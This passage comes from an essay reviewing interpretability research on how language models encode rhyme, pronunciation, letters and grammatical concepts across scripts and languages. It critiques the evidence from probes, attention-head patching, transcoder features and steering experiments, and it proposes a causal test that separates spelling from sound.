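where ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c is the strength. For "leet", they replaced the vowel of "feet" with the vowel of "bet". As c increased, the model's suggested rhymes switched from the old vowel to the new one.

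At low strengths, attempts to change the vowel of "store" to that of "bet" produced words with the vowel of "feet" instead. This happened with several words that had the same vowel as "store". Moving along one direction can therefore change other properties, so a changed output doesn't always mean that the direction is labelled correctly.

### The phoneme mover head

McLaughlin and colleagues patched each of the model's attention heads and MLPs to find out which part carries a word's sound to the answer. Attention heads copy information from one token position to another. The patching used two prompts that asked for rhymes with different words, such as "clean" (the model answered "keen") and "track" ("back").

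One attention head in layer 12, which the researchers call a "phoneme mover head", had an effect of 0.48 out of 1. The next largest effect was 0.19, and the average was 0.002. When the model is about to answer, this head attends to the word that the model has to rhyme with.

They decoded its output by checking which tokens it made more likely. Most of these tokens sounded something like the target word, and some were in other scripts. The tokens for "plush" included the Arabic letter for "sh", those for "clean" included a piece of Hindi text pronounced "een", and those for "grab" included the Japanese character for "bu".

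None of these tokens shares a letter with the English word, so the information shared across scripts can't be the particular characters. But the evidence is a handful of decoded examples from one small model. The paper does not count how often similar-sounding tokens in other scripts appear, or compare that with chance. The head may also have learned some matches from borrowed words. Japanese borrowed "club" as "kurabu", for example, so the character for "bu" often represents a final b in English words.

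The evidence for English rhymes is a little broader. The researchers checked 100 runs by hand and called the head's output coherent if five of its top ten tokens had sounds similar to the target rhyme. The model's own top ten predictions included a correct rhyme in 55 runs, and the head's output was coherent in all of them. In another 25 runs, the output was coherent but the model failed to find a rhyme, so coherent output from the head seems necessary but not sufficient.

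Two other heads, in later layers, attend to the same word. The model lost its usual way of rhyming only when the researchers switched off all three heads. It then tended to write a single letter followed by an ending, such as "l" and "ush". A researcher who switched off only one of the heads could wrongly conclude that it had no role.

### Sound without an alphabet

Sound is easier to separate from spelling in Chinese, because most characters do not spell out their pronunciation, though some contain a component that hints at it. *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (Ji, Hu and Hu, 2026) examines the three parts of a Mandarin syllable. In "bǎi", these are the initial "b", the final "ai" and the tone (the pitch pattern, marked above the a).

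Their linear probes recovered initials, finals and tones from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, for characters the probes had not been trained on. The scores, minus those of a probe trained on shuffled labels, were 0.71 for initials, 0.71 for finals and 0.48 for tones. The tone figure is lower partly because there are only four tones, so the shuffled-label probe guesses correctly more often. A model can therefore represent sound without letters to learn it from, and a feature that works across several scripts could be a sound feature even if none of the scripts is alphabetic.

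Steering along the directions for initials and finals changed the model's output systematically, but steering along the direction for tone had much less effect, even though the probes could easily read tone from the embeddings. Training a related model on audio made the sounds easier to read from its activations but did not make steering more effective.

### Rhyme features in a poem

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for features involved in rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features and traced how those features affect one another. In one example, the model wrote a couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit".

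Features that the researchers labelled "rhyming with eet/it/et" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. These features activated others for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the planned words and injected a feature for "green", the model became more likely to end the line with "green". The same change had no effect at any other position they tried.

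The rhyme label covers several vowels and spellings, which suggests that the feature represents sound. But "grab it" and "rabbit" also end in the same two letters, so this example can't rule out a spelling feature. A better test would use pairs such as "blue" and "shoe", which rhyme but have different endings, and pairs such as "love" and "move", which look like rhymes but aren't. A sound feature should link only pairs like "blue" and "shoe", while a feature for the final letters should link only pairs like "love" and "move".

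The "green" feature also fires on misspellings of "green". It could be responding to a partial match on the letters, but it could just as well be tracking the meaning, since the rest of the sentence usually makes the intended word clear.

These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found features for planned words in about half of the poems.

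### Rhyme groups made with a dictionary

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, where "prolepsis" means committing to an answer early, Jacopin (2026) reports 35 rhyme groups among the transcoder features of Gemma 2 2B and 12 among those of Llama 3.2 1B. One Gemma group contains "found", "round", "around" and "ground". Jacopin takes these groups as evidence that the features encode words that sound alike.

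However, the groups come from Jacopin's method. He compared the output direction of every feature with the embedding of every token, and kept those features whose closest token was a complete English word. This left 287 of about 426,000 features in Gemma. He then looked up the words in a pronouncing dictionary and grouped those with the same ending.

Each feature in a group promotes its own word, and the rhymes between those words come from the dictionary. Any list of 287 common English words would contain many rhymes, so the groups are not evidence about the model without a comparison with random lists. One of the Llama groups consists of "the" and "le", which look more like translations than rhymes.

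Jacopin's search for programming terms also suggests that some features group words by meaning. Features in a larger Gemma transcoder that promote the English word "for" also promote its equivalents in Russian, Farsi, Greek, German and Indonesian, which have little in common in sound or spelling. These other tokens are evidence against a grouping based on an "-or" sound, which "for", "or" and "your" alone might suggest.

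The steering experiments work better as evidence about single words. In a poem whose natural rhyme was "out", suppressing the "out" features and injecting the "around" feature raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%. But only nine of the 136 combinations Jacopin tried on this transcoder gave the injected word a probability of 10% or more.

The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning in Claude. According to a July 2026 correction, the intervention works at the last token of the prompt, and the line break has no causal effect in these models. Injecting a feature that promotes "around" just before the model writes a word could make that word more likely without involving rhyme.

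### Shared concepts and language-specific circuits

Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses some of the same features when it answers a question in different languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, shared features lead to a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question, so the model has both shared and language-specific parts. The proportion of features common to several languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

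This is good evidence that models share meanings across languages, but not that they share spelling features. Spelling information matters mainly when a model reads or writes a word, which is also when it processes the forms of a particular language. A model could therefore have high overlap between languages in the middle of its processing and still have separate spelling features for each language.

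### Grammatical features shared by many languages

Grammar is closer to spelling, because many languages mark it with word endings. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* studies grammatical concepts in 23 languages. The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of language and concept, such as gender in French, on activations from layer 16. They then used attribution patching to find the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe.

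For the same concept, the sets of features in different languages overlapped by up to 50%. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender. Different concepts also overlapped, by 14% on average. Singular and masculine shared 41% of their features. Many words express both, such as French "il" ("he").

The researchers called a feature multilingual if it was in the top set for at least two languages, which is a low threshold. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all these features reduced the probes' average accuracy to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of them caused most of that drop, reducing accuracy to 64%.

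Those figures measure the effect on probes, so the researchers also steered the model as it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They chose one feature for each concept and set its activation to a multiple of the highest value they had recorded. This often changed the translation as intended, for example from present to past tense, and rarely changed other grammatical properties. For some concepts, though, changing one feature was often not enough.

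They had to adjust the strength for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. Some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's writing, as was also true of the tone directions in Chinese.

### How a plural feature can look like a suffix detector

Suppose a feature fires on "cars" and its Spanish and French translations, "coches" and "voitures". All three words are plural and end in -s. A labelling model could easily describe the feature as "words ending in -s in several languages", and more examples from the same three languages would mostly support that label.

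| Word | Ends in s | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|
| cars | yes | yes |
| coches (Spanish, "cars") | yes | yes |
| children | no | yes |
| libri (Italian, "books") | no | yes |
| книги (knigi, Russian, "books") | no | yes |
| bus | yes | no |
| Haus (German, "house") | yes | no |
| walks (as in "she walks") | yes | no |

Any of these words except the first two can distinguish between the explanations. A feature for plural nouns should fire on "children", "libri" and "книги", while a feature for the final letter should fire on "bus", "Haus" and "walks". "Walks" is especially useful because its s is a suffix, so if the feature doesn't fire on it, the reason can't be that the feature ignores an s that belongs to the stem.

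Steering can also help show whether a feature represents grammar or just spelling. French usually adds -s to a plural noun, while Turkish adds -ler or -lar. If strengthening one feature makes translations plural in both languages, the feature can't simply be promoting the letter s.

Graded activation makes it more likely that a grammatical feature will be mistaken for a spelling feature. A plural feature might fire strongly on "cars" and weakly on "bus", because the model briefly treats the final s as a possible plural. The feature would then appear to partly match spelling, though its main role is grammatical.

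### What a causal test of a letter feature would need

A causal test should use a task in which letters, sound and grammar call for different answers. "Hour" is a good test word because it starts with the consonant letter "h" but takes "an", since its first sound is a vowel. A researcher can ask the model for the word's first letter and for its article. If the model stores the two separately, the researcher should be able to change either answer without affecting the other.

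| Change made to "hour" | First letter | Article |
|---|---|---|
| none | h | an |
| replace the "starts with h" feature with "starts with m" | m | an |
| move the a/an direction towards "a" | h | a |

If replacing the letter feature also changed the article to "a", the feature would probably carry some information about sound, or the intervention would be too crude to separate spelling from sound. If the intervention does separate them, the first column of answers should change a lot and the second hardly at all.

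To test whether the feature generalises, the researcher would find it using English words and then change it in words from other languages, such as French "heure" ("hour") and German "Haus" ("house"). Each prompt should ask for the first letter in the same way. Dividing the effect in French or German by the effect in English would show how much of the feature's role carries over. A Serbian version would replace the feature for "š" in "škola" and "школа", the Latin and Cyrillic spellings of "school". If the feature represents the Latin letter, replacing it should have an effect only on "škola".

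The test also needs several safeguards:

- **Normal strengths.** The changed activation should stay within the range that occurs in ordinary text, since extreme values can produce nonsense in any language.
- **Comparison features.** Changing other features by the same amount shows how much damage an arbitrary intervention does. Verma and colleagues saw a model mix Hindi and Latin letters within a word after they switched off some of its neurons, which shows that an intervention can disturb spelling even when nobody has identified a letter feature.
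- **Backups.** Ablating one feature may have no effect if others carry the same information, as with the three rhyming heads. Absorption is a particular problem here. On "short", the S feature is already silent, so switching it off can't change anything.
- **The right position.** Steering worked at only one position in the poem, so a letter feature needs testing at the token that contains the letter, not just at the end of the prompt.

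Even a clear effect on the output would not prove that the feature's label is right, because an intervention mostly tests what a feature adds to the activation, not when it fires. For example, the "short" feature fires only on forms of the word "short", but it would look like a feature for words that begin with S if we judged it only by its effect on naming the first letter.
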